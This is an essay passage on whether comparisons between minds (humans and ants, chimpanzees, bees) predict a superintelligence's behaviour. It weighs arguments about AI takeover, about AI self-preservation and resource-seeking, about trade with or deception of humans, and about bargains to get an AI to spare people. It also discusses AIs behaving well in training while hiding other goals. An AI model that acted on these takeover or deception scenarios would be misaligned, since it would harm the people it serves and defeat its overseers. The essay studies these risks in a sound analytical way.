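# Analogies for reasoning about the behaviour of superhuman intelligence

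## What a comparison between minds can and cannot predict

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Nobody has one to study yet, so people often predict how it would behave by comparing it to unequal pairs of minds they can observe, such as humans and ants, humans and gorillas, a club chess player and a chess engine, or an infant and its mother. Others argue from human character and expect such a machine to be ambitious, lazy or bored.

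One argument compares a superintelligence to a construction crew building a road. The crew has nothing against ants, but it destroys the anthills along the route because they are in the way and nobody on the crew cares much what happens to ants. According to the argument, a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above ants, so it would destroy people who were in its way, even if it didn't hate them.

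Whether that argument is good depends on what "as far above" means, and on whether the cause of the crew's behaviour would also be present in a machine.

### Superintelligence and the ladder of intelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Most writers now follow some form of this definition, which leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies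 and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

Both definitions are about what the system can do. Neither contains anything about what it wants.

The phrase "as far above people as people are above ants" adds to the definition a picture of a single ladder, with insects near the bottom, humans some way up, and empty rungs above. Good (1962) gave an early version of this picture in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He guessed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine at the level of a baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would require only "a further small percentage increase in cost" beyond that.

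Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used to draw the ladder of intelligence in his lectures. He wrote in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that, in everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. His own diagram puts the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein close together at the left end of a line that continues far to the right. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that the differences between their brains are minor tuning compared with the differences between either of them and a chimpanzee.

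The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about minds the size of planets, though he conceded that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. A better argument for Hofstadter's view is that Yudkowsky was measuring how similar two brains are, and measuring what two people can do may give a very different spacing. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes much the same point as Yudkowsky, using Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose brains would look nearly identical side by side. But a footnote adds that differences which look small can be functionally profound. If so, similar brains are poor evidence of similar ability. This objection doesn't affect the diagram's open right-hand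 end. Good had already offered a physical reason for leaving it open, since the human head may be about as large as it can get without making its owner top-heavy, and machines don't have this limit.

A more basic objection is that intelligence is not a single number. The computer scientist Boaz Barak raises it in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), against the idea that AI is like a new species. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so by that analogy an AI with a "brain" three times the size of ours might compare to us as we do to chimpanzees. Barak replies that a rating puts chess players in order, but mathematicians have nothing like it, even though their field is about as purely intellectual as fields get. The theorems one top mathematician can prove are not a subset of those another can prove. Many skills did improve together in human evolution,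 but that correlation need not hold for AI.

Barak also tried to estimate how long people and AIs would be better at different things. Suppose that the hardest human skill takes X orders of magnitude more computing power to match than the easiest. If progress came mainly from cheaper chips, with computing power doubling about every two years, each order of magnitude would take roughly seven years, and the whole period roughly 7X years. Faster growth in computing power, or better algorithms, would shorten it, so the estimate is a better guide to the shape of the transition than to its date.

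Suppose we describe each mind by a list of scores, one for each skill, and say that one mind dominates another if it scores higher on all of them. Most pairs of human experts are then incomparable. A superintelligence dominates every human, or very nearly, by definition, so Barak's objection to the ant argument bears on when such a system will exist, if ever, and not on whether it would outrank people. (He doubts that building one will ever be worth the cost.) But this ordering doesn't measure distance, so it doesn't show how the step from human to superintelligence compares in size with the step from ant to human. Anyone whose argument depends on the size of the capability gap, meaning the difference in what two parties can work out and bring about, has to say which capabilities they have in mind and why those would decide the outcome.

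### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy. A familiar source case resembles an unfamiliar target case in certain known respects. The source also has some further feature, so the argument concludes that the target has that feature too, or a similar one. In the ant argument, the source is the relationship between people and ants, the target is the relationship between a superintelligence and people, and the further feature is destruction without malice.

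This form of argument doesn't work as a rule of inference, because it allows far too many bad conclusions. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to live in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do. Adding up similarities doesn't help either, since there is no agreed way to count them and most are irrelevant to the conclusion.

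Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book shaped most later work on the subject, drew a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations are resemblances between the columns, such as the crew being more capable than the ants and the machine being more capable than the people. Vertical relations connect features of a case within a single column, and Hesse required them to be causal. The crew's greater capability must help bring about the destruction of the anthill, not just accompany it, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target.

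Hesse's condition is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, noted that pointed metal attracts laboratory electricity, and proposed an experiment to test whether it also attracts lightning. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but a strong correlation was enough to justify the experiment. Unlike Franklin, people who argue about superintelligence mostly can't run the experiments that would test their analogies, so it is hard for them to avoid asking whether a cause links the known similarities to the predicted one.

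In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The ant argument therefore does not require a superintelligence to resemble a person, or a person to resemble an ant. It requires a shared pattern, such as a stronger party wanting ground that a weaker party occupies. Gentner's research also found that people prefer analogies in which many relations match and fit together. This preference can mislead people who do not know how each matching feature affects the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life may exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen, which makes it a closer match to Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold works against life, so the ancient planet is the likelier home for it.

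The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) that a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship that can be generalised. The source must have a definite connection between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries over. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy, meaning no difference between the cases that breaks the connection. For example, ants and people have different numbers of legs, but this difference is not critical to an argument about road building because people's reasons for building roads have nothing to do with legs.

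For comparisons between minds, all this comes down to four questions:

1. Does the familiar case really turn out the way the argument needs?
2. What causes that outcome?
3. Is there reason to expect the same cause with a superintelligence, and does any known difference block it?
4. Are there other familiar cases with the same cause, and do they turn out the same way?

The last question is there because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the presentation of an analogical argument as "always partisan". An advocate chooses and describes the case. Looking for a second case is an easy way to check the first.

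In the road crew analogy, the anthill is destroyed for at least two reasons. The crew has the means to move the earth, and nobody on it has a strong enough reason to go round. A superintelligence would plausibly have the means, or be good at acquiring them, but its intelligence alone doesn't determine whether it would have a reason to go round. A crew of entomologists with the same bulldozers might well move the road. The argument therefore needs a separate claim about the machine's motives, however intelligent the machine is.

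### Possibility, power and behaviour

Even good analogies are weak arguments. Kenny Easwaran observes in his review of *By Parallel Reasoning* that people typically turn to them in domains they don't yet understand well enough for anything more definitive. How much this weakness matters depends on what the analogy is for. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants. John Stuart Mill dismissed the argument because people knew so little about the planets. L. Susan Stebbing, writing in the twentieth century, found it quite plausible because Reid was claiming so little. Both judgments have some merit, since the same resemblances can make an idea worth investigating without making it likely.

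People usually compare minds to support one of three conclusions, and they easily shift from one to another. The most modest conclusion is that something is possible, for example that one creature can ruin another without hating it. A single true case is enough to make this possibility worth taking seriously for AI, but it doesn't show how often to expect it.

A stronger conclusion is that one side would have power over the other. Supporting it requires explaining how capability leads to control. The usual example is gorillas, whose survival now depends largely on what humans decide. Anyone who uses this example has to show that human intelligence caused that dependence.

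The boldest conclusion drawn from a comparison between minds is about what the stronger side would do with its power. It might kill the weaker side, trade with it, look after it or ignore it, depending on what it wants. Bostrom's 2012 paper gives the standard reason for thinking that familiar minds are a poor guide to what it would want. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and an agent could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach as well as to pursue any other goal. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Expecting it to have human motives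 without evidence is anthropomorphism. Bostrom borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky, the old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive because human men would.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely in the systems companies build, and Bostrom warns that giving a machine a chosen goal might be difficult in practice.

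Bostrom argues that some behaviour may be predictable even if goals can vary this freely. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring resources is an obvious candidate. Survival is another, since an agent can usually do more for its future plans if it still exists. A third is keeping the same final goal, since an agent that stops wanting something will probably stop working for it. It is disputed whether the thesis implies anything as strong as a search for power.

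In 2012, Bostrom gave three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would want. The first is design. If its makers can reliably give it a goal, it will pursue that goal. The second is inheritance. A machine made by copying a particular human brain might keep that person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The third is convergence, which applies when many different final goals would give a machine reason to want the same means. Comparisons between minds can be tested against these grounds. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be lazy or vain because clever people sometimes are is relying on inheritance. Language models make that expectation harder to dismiss than it was in 2012, because they are trained on large amounts of human text, even though they aren't copies of anyone's brain. The ant argument relies on convergence, which makes it somewhat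 stronger. The crew wants the land as a means to something else, and a great many final goals would give a superintelligence a similar reason. But the argument doesn't justify its assumption that the machine would have nothing to weigh against that reason, such as some concern for the people living there.

### Why a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever?

The economic researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) thinks that people concerned about AI risk should mostly stop arguing by analogy. His *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* collects ten comparisons from well-known figures. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares building AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares AI to nuclear weapons. Barnett objects that people learn almost nothing from such comparisons about how real AIs work, yet come away with the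 impression that they have a model of one.

Barnett's best example comes from an interview in which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when small, but it is alien to its keepers, and as an adult it could tear their faces off however well they raised it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been "equally valid". The chimpanzee is enough to show that an AI could, logically, turn out to have goals its makers did not intend. But he sees no reason to prefer it to the dog for showing that this is plausible, except that the chimpanzee is a frightening image and the dog a pleasant one.

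Some experimental evidence supports the worry that people choose comparisons for the wrong reasons. In a 2015 study that Gentner describes, Trench and Minervino gave people a situation that matched the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them for a persuasive analogy. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent used the film, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying pattern matched. The participants were not AI researchers, and Gentner notes that experts get better at finding the deeper matches in their own field, but nobody has experience of superintelligence itself.

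Still, calling the two analogies "equally valid" overlooks why the animals behave as they do. Golden retrievers are gentle in large part because breeders selected them for it. Nobody has done this with chimpanzees, and a kind upbringing doesn't make up for it. AI developers do select their systems for good behaviour, which counts in favour of the dog analogy. But developers may have to judge systems that understand the test better than they do, a problem dog breeders never faced. Chris Leong, who defended Cotra in the comments under Barnett's post, said the chimpanzee analogy was useful as a reminder that appearances can deceive. Barnett agreed that they can, but saw no strong reason to think that they do in this case. By then they were arguing about whether good behaviour in training is evidence of good behaviour later on, a question that researchers can study directly in AI and that the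 animal analogies could do little more to answer.

Barnett allows analogies for explaining an idea or conveying a picture. He also allows them as part of a reference class, a set of similar past cases used to estimate how often something happens, provided one searches for all the relevant cases instead of choosing the ones that suit. Barak's advice is easier to follow. He suggests comparing a specific aspect of AI, or specific systems used in a specific way, to X instead of saying "AI is like X".

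Barnett wants to replace the analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. He also sketches the future he expects, which he calls a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". AIs will grow up inside human society, learn from human data and share many human concepts, and people will inspect them and keep the ones they trust. He says the sketch is deliberately evocative and is not an argument. David Manheim, another commenter under Barnett's post, was not persuaded that this was an improvement. These AIs don't exist yet, and Barnett had offered no explicit model of them, so his extrapolation also rested on informal judgement. Manheim called it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and added that an open analogy at least lets people see what the argument is. Even the word "straightforward" suggests motion in a straight line, when the trend might curve or jump.

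Manheim is right that an extrapolation has the form of a comparison, with today's AI as the source case and later AI as the target, so the same questions apply to it as to any other comparison. It has a large advantage over comparisons with ants and chimpanzees, because today's systems and later ones are likely to share many causes, including the human data and the developers' selection, and researchers can experiment on today's systems to find out what those causes do. But Barnett offered his picture for the period in which AIs "match and begin to slightly exceed human intelligence". A superintelligence is by definition well past that point, and there the extrapolation depends on whether people can still select for good behaviour in systems whose work they can no longer follow.

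## Humans and ants: indifference, trade and removal

The best-known version of the ant comparison comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions from Reddit users in October 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his answers about AI. A teacher who told every AI class that software has no evil intentions asked whether Hawking disagreed. Hawking agreed with the teacher and replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He wrote that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't have to hate ants to flood an anthill, and that he didn't want humanity to end up in the position of those ants. *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (World Economic Forum, 2018) quotes a text published that year in which he repeated the passage almost word for word.

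The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016) used the ant analogy in his TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Harris conceded that people sometimes take pains not to hurt ants, and step over them on the pavement. But when ants seriously get in the way of a goal, such as constructing a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, quotes the line about annihilation but omits the concession. The omission is unfortunate because the concession is evidence that people give ants a little weight when sparing them requires almost no sacrifice. Much of the later argument about superintelligence concerns whether sparing humans would require as little sacrifice, and whether a machine would give us even that much weight.

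Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, used animals in general for his analogy in a film that *The Guardian* released in November 2023. He said that humans love animals but don't ask their permission to build a highway between two cities. He expected the same relationship "by default" between people and AIs that are truly autonomous and act on their own behalf. His version is bolder than Hawking's because it predicts that even a machine with some affection for people might build over them.

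The comparison is good at correcting a common mistake. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that nearly all the informed writing on superintelligence locates the risk in indifference, and treats a spontaneous robot uprising as an anthropomorphic fantasy. To predict what a superintelligence would do to people, though, one needs a longer argument:

1. The machine does not hate people.
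2. It wants something that people occupy, use or consist of.
3. It has no reason to hold back that outweighs what it would gain.
4. So it takes what it wants, and people die.

The absence of hatred answers the objection that machines aren't malicious, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The argument also assumes that the machine could get its way, which depends on intelligence and control.

Hawking's reason for the conflict over resources was that resources help with almost any goal, which doesn't depend on the comparison with ants. He cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for this idea, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

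As with the road crew, this leaves open whether the machine would have a reason to avoid harming people. It might find them useful, care about them slightly, or worry about what would happen to it if it harmed them. Ants mostly can't give us these reasons, but that doesn't mean we couldn't give them to a machine.

### What has happened to the ants

Patrick Schultheiss, Sabine Nooten and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or some 2.5 million for every person. Schultheiss told a reporter that they had "no idea" whether the number was falling.

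Other insects appear to be doing worse. Only half of the bumblebee species that lived in Oklahoma in 1949 were still there in 2013. A 2019 review warned that more than 40 percent of insect species may go extinct. Scientists dispute how bad the decline is because they have much poorer records for insects than for mammals. Some species benefit when others decline. The common eastern bumblebee, for example, is spreading in the United States because it tolerates pesticides.

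Most of this damage fits Hawking's picture. Habitat loss and climate change kill insects as a side effect of farming, building and burning fuel. Pesticides are a mixed case, because a farmer who sprays a field means to kill pests but also kills harmless insects. People who put down ant poison in the kitchen do intend to kill ants, but most would be just as happy if the ants left, and few want to rid the world of them.

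The familiar example of a construction crew destroying an anthill shows how indifference can wipe out one colony, but it doesn't show that indifference leads to extinction. People have destroyed countless nests without coming anywhere near to eliminating ants as a group. Ants survive because human projects leave a lot of ground unused, ants can live in the gaps, and hunting down the rest would take a lot of effort for no benefit. Anyone who uses the comparison to predict human extinction has to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't leave gaps too. The usual explanation is that it would use far more of the available land and energy than humans do, but that comes from a theory about its goals and abilities, not from observing how humans treat ants.

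The survival of ants offers people limited comfort. There are more than 14,000 known ant species, and ants as a group could lose hundreds of them and still thrive. Humans are a single large-bodied species that needs a lot of food and space.

### Why don't we trade with ants?

When someone suggests that a superintelligence might trade with us instead of killing us, a common reply is that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) took this reply literally and asked why we don't.

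Grace thinks the reply is broadly wrong in seeming to assume that ants have nothing we want, and that if they did we could take it. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to cracks, check inside walls for leaks or smoke, and keep other insects off crops, as farmers have used them to do since about 400 AD. We couldn't get most of these services by force. If we attack an ant colony, we can kill the ants and take their dirt, but we can't make them mend a pipe. More generally, Grace argues that trade often creates something new, because one side can do what the other needs, rather than only swapping existing objects that the stronger side could steal.

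Grace also checks whether we could afford to pay the ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms. That much sugar costs around $3, and she raises the wage to $5 because ants that gather food usually collect more than they eat themselves. To estimate how much work this would buy, she uses meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams, so a colony could clean the floor for around $5 a day. At the $35 an hour she found for light cleaning, $5 buys less than nine minutes of a human cleaner's time.

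These are rough guesses, and picking meat off one carcass is easier to organise than finding crumbs under forty chairs. But sweeping a floor is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people. Cleaning the inside of a pipe is much harder than sweeping for people, but probably not much harder for ants. Even if Grace's estimate is off by a factor of several, there would still be work that we would gladly trade with ants to get done.

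She thinks we don't because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. Even a very crude exchange would help both sides. If ants understood that leaving the house at once would get them a plate of honey in the garden, and that staying would get them killed, most of them would live and we wouldn't have to kill them. A commenter under *Comparative advantage and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a similar deal in which people supply mosquitoes with large quantities of stored blood and mosquitoes never bite anyone again. Both species would be much better off, but we have no way to propose the deal to mosquitoes.

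Grace concludes that the main reason we don't trade with ants would not apply to trade between AI and people, because an AI could talk to us.

Several commenters on Grace's essay thought she had put too much weight on language. They argued that ants couldn't plan the cleaning of a building even if someone explained the job to them, and that ants that agreed to leave a house might be back in a week. Grace partly concedes this, noting that ants may lack the concepts for a deal and the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. But people have both, and they make and keep agreements all the time. A superintelligence may have ideas that no human could follow, but humans could understand an offer to spare them if they moved elsewhere.

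A more worrying comment was that people do communicate with ants, in a limited way. They have worked out what signals food to an ant, and they mostly use this knowledge to deceive ants into eating poison bait. Communication makes both trade and fraud possible, and a party that is much better at persuasion may find fraud easier than trade.

Grace's most important concession is that there may eventually be nothing we can do that AI can't, whereas ants can do many things that we can't. We would then be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if we could talk to them. She adds that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while. This is plausible for the first powerful systems, which may be short of good robots. It is less plausible for a superintelligence that has had time to build whatever machines it wants, because it wouldn't need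 people for their minds and might have little use for their manual labour either.

### Bees, dogs and slaves

Some of Grace's commenters pointed out that people do have something like an economic relationship with bees. Bees get shelter and care, and beekeepers get honey and pollination. Bees matter to human plans, so a huge gap in intelligence doesn't necessarily make the weaker side irrelevant.

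Another commenter replied that this isn't trade, and described what beekeepers do. They breed bees selectively, sometimes by artificial insemination, and kill queens that perform badly. They calm hives with smoke, move them on trucks, and at the end of the summer take the honey and leave cheap corn syrup in its place. The commenter quoted the biologist Thomas Seeley, who says nobody disputes that free-living bees have "a better, easier life". Dogs do better than bees, but a film company that earns millions from a dog still gives it biscuits in return. People who wanted a more obedient wolf bred dogs instead of negotiating with wolves.

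Bees are a useful test of Grace's argument because people can't talk to them any more than they can talk to ants. People still keep bees because bees naturally do things people want. Usefulness can therefore protect a species without communication. But it doesn't guarantee good treatment, and it gives the stronger side a reason to redesign the weaker one.

Human slavery is a harder case for her. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and could have offered them wages, but they used force because it was cheaper and the law allowed it. The two sides were equally intelligent, so the cause was a gap in power, with nobody willing or able to stop the owners. If such a gap can prevent trade between people who share a language, then being able to communicate with a superintelligence removes one obstacle to trade but leaves a larger one.

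### Comparative advantage and its limit

Economists have an argument that seems to show people and AI could still trade even if AI becomes better than people at everything. It depends on comparative advantage, which means being able to make something while giving up less of other goods than another producer would. Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour making either computer chips or reports.

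| | Chips in an hour | Reports in an hour | Chips forgone per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Human | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is better at both jobs. But it gives up a whole chip for every report it writes, while the human gives up only a tenth of a chip. Suppose they trade at half a chip per report. The AI gets 10 reports for 5 chips. It would have given up 10 chips to write them itself, so it gains 5. The human spends an hour writing the reports and receives 5 chips, but could have made only 1 in that hour, so the human gains 4. Any rate between a tenth of a chip and a whole chip per report leaves both better off.

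This result is correct, but people often use it to support conclusions that don't follow from it. It compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with taking the other party's property.

The human needs food, shelter and warmth, which use land and energy. Suppose the AI could gain 20 chips by taking the land and energy that support the human for that hour and using them itself. It would gain only 5 by trading. Even at a tenth of a chip per report, the lowest price the human could accept without losing out, the AI would gain only 9 chips by trading, so it would still do better by taking the land and energy.

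In general, let G be what the AI gains from trade, R what it could make from the human's resources, and C the cost of taking them, all measured over the same period. The AI gains more by taking than by trading whenever R − C is greater than G. If resistance or the loss of other trading partners raised C to 16 chips, the AI would gain only 4 chips by taking and would do better to trade. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* likewise concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with you if guarantees already protect you, but adds no security of its own.

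The human can lose even if the AI respects property and never uses force. The AI would not pay more than a chip for a report, since it can write one at that cost, so the human can earn at most 10 chips an hour. If AIs bid up the rent on land and the price of energy until an hour of human life costs 20 chips, a person who owns nothing can't afford to stay alive by working. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes this point with horses. People still keep some for pleasure, but far fewer than before the car, and no law of economics guarantees that the market will pay a worker enough to live on. The economist Noah Smith has used comparative advantage to argue that people will keep well-paid jobs, but *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* reports that he allows the argument can fail if people and AIs compete for something scarce, such as energy.

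The main disagreement is about how large C would be. Barnett thinks that people underestimate it. He points out that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has no reason to, because it would lose more than it gained. People would resist an AI that tried to kill them for their resources, and other AIs might stop trusting it. Barnett's critics reply that a superintelligence could invent weapons that left no time for resistance, and that other AIs might not care what happened to humans. If both were true, C would be close to zero. I see no way to settle this by thinking about ants, because they have no allies or courts and can do little to resist us.

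### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Some optimists expect no trade with a superintelligence and hope only that it will leave us alone, because the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system. Yudkowsky attacked this hope in 2024 with a comparison of his own.

Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would have to give up that fraction of its energy to let sunlight reach us. Yudkowsky compares this to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion at the time. The same fraction of his fortune is $77, and Arnault won't give you $77 just because he is rich. You couldn't reliably get the money by selling him a biscuit either, even if he wanted one, because he can buy biscuits more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, it would be odd if people happened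 to be the best use of the Earth's share of sunlight by the superintelligence's standards.

The argument works within the narrow scope he claimed for it. Wealth lets someone afford a gift but doesn't give them a reason to make it. A machine that didn't care about people at all would lose a little by leaving the gap and gain nothing.

The machine might still care a little about humans. Readers soon pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put his charity at around $100 million, which is about 0.06% of $170 billion and more than a million times the share that Earth would need. Yudkowsky answered that rich people give to causes of their own choosing, and you are unlikely to be one of them. This fairly describes a stranger writing to Arnault, but it is less clear that humanity would be a stranger to a machine that humans had built. Some readers thought that having created the machine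 would make us special to it, and others thought that this was vanity.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, used the small numbers to argue against the pessimists in a reply to Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay that was partly a response to Grace. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and we spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on treating fictional characters well and on respecting gods that most of us doubt exist. If sparing people takes so few resources, then even a very slight preference for keeping them alive, or for getting rid of them, would determine what the AI does.

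This is Harris's pavement again. We do step over ants when it costs us nothing but a slightly longer stride.

Soares replied that his essay was about a completely indifferent machine, which Christiano's argument doesn't address. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". But the AI might satisfy this preference by building an improved imitation of humanity and discarding the original. People who care about nature might similarly redesign wild animals to suffer less, if they could. I think this is a good objection to the assumption that slight care would be enough, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would be more likely to build the imitation than to keep the original.

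### Leaving for space

If the machine needs more room, it could expand into space. The asteroids contain plenty of material, and it is easier to launch things from a small, airless body with weak gravity than from the Earth. Ants have benefited in a similar way because people often prefer to build where building is easy.

Soares answers that an indifferent machine could mine both the asteroids and the Earth, as long as mining the Earth yielded more energy than it used. The machine could also kill everyone without touching the Earth, by enclosing the Sun or taking it apart, which would freeze the planet. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us. The next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away, so a machine that went into space to get as much matter and energy as it could would go to the Sun first.

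Still, the machine would presumably start on Earth, where Christiano thinks ordinary industry would endanger humans sooner than a Dyson sphere would. If an AI built up its industry as fast as possible, the waste and heat could ruin the climate for humans. This is much closer to Hawking's reservoir, which floods the anthill as a side effect. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay the machine by about a month, a trivial loss over the long run. But if several AIs were fighting one another, even a few days could decide who won, and they might all be unwilling to wait.

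An AI might also have a reason to kill people that a construction company doesn't have to kill ants. Humans who have built one superintelligence might build a rival to it, and Soares argues that removing us would be easier than guarding against whatever we made next. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, disagreed. He argued that a superintelligent civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using only a minute share of its resources. If he is right, this reason applies mainly to a weaker AI that is still struggling for control.

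Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly argues that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. These are personal judgements about a very speculative subject, but they show that someone can accept Hawking's point about the anthill and still doubt that an AI would kill everyone.

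### Striking a bargain

Ants never had a chance to negotiate with humans before humans became powerful, but people have that chance with AI because weaker systems come first. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the case for negotiating. An AI that could try to seize power, but couldn't be sure of succeeding, might accept a deal if offered one. The law professor Peter Salib points out that an agent with no cooperative options can only act uncooperatively.

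The deal would be hard to sustain. An AI might promise to look after people once it became powerful, but by then nobody could force it to keep its word. People would have to judge whether the promise was sincere, even though the AI would have every reason to seem trustworthy. If they could do that reliably, they would already have solved much of the problem of building a trustworthy AI.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes a way to influence an AI that has already taken over. He imagines that humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads across the universe. Humanity then runs many simulations of civilisations that are about to lose control of their AI, realistic enough that a young AI inside one can't tell it from the real world. If the AI takes over but leaves its humans alive and free, the simulators give it ten real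 planets, but if it harms them, it gets at best a computer to run on.

A real AI that has just taken over the real Earth knows that it might be in one of these simulations. If the probability that it is in one is p, then by sparing the Earth it gains ten planets with probability p and loses the use of one planet with probability 1 − p. If it wants as many planets as possible, it should spare us when 10p > 1 − p, which is when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent. It also has to commit permanently to this decision before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

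Soares had raised several objections to such ideas. Humanity's chance of success might be so small that the winners could never offer enough to save the losers. The winners might also prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi answers that many people would gladly give up a few distant planets to save an Earth, and promises to do so himself if he gets the chance. He doesn't claim the plan is reliable, and he accepts that a takeover could kill many people before any such bargain took effect.

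The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on p, and nobody knows how a superintelligence would estimate it. The proposal also works only if the machine weighs simulated worlds as Matolcsi expects and is willing to restrict its own actions because of the result. It offers a possible reason for a superintelligence to spare humans, which ants could not offer a construction crew, but the reason is too weak to rely on.

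## Ants instructing humans: whether the weaker side could understand the other's options

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2025) argues that even if engineers could make a superintelligence obedient, the people instructing it might not know what to ask for. He expects it to have options that no human has thought of and that human concepts fit awkwardly at best.

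A human author can't describe an option that no human could think of. The analogy therefore puts humans in the place of the superintelligence and ants in our place. The question is how the ants could have got humans to serve them well. Readers know about infectious disease and other planets, so they can see what the ants are missing.

Conitzer uses "alignment" to mean that the humans do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. Looking after the ants well by human standards isn't enough, because then the ants wouldn't be directing anything. He also assumes that every arrangement he describes is technically possible, so the only remaining question is whether the ants should want it.

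### Seven ways to serve an ant

Conitzer presents the arrangements as short memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colony and kill anteaters with spears. Ants can understand these jobs, and they get good bridges and brave guards. But the humans never study anything beyond their work, so they have no theory of disease. When ants start dying in large numbers, the humans keep doing their jobs well but don't know what to do about the deaths, and the colonies collapse.

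Giving the humans more freedom can make things worse for the ants. In the second memoir, the humans feel a deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony, and they may pursue that satisfaction however they like. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants before it is killed. This saddens the humans, but the system gives them the most satisfaction on average. The ants still have land and guards, but they would be better off without humans.

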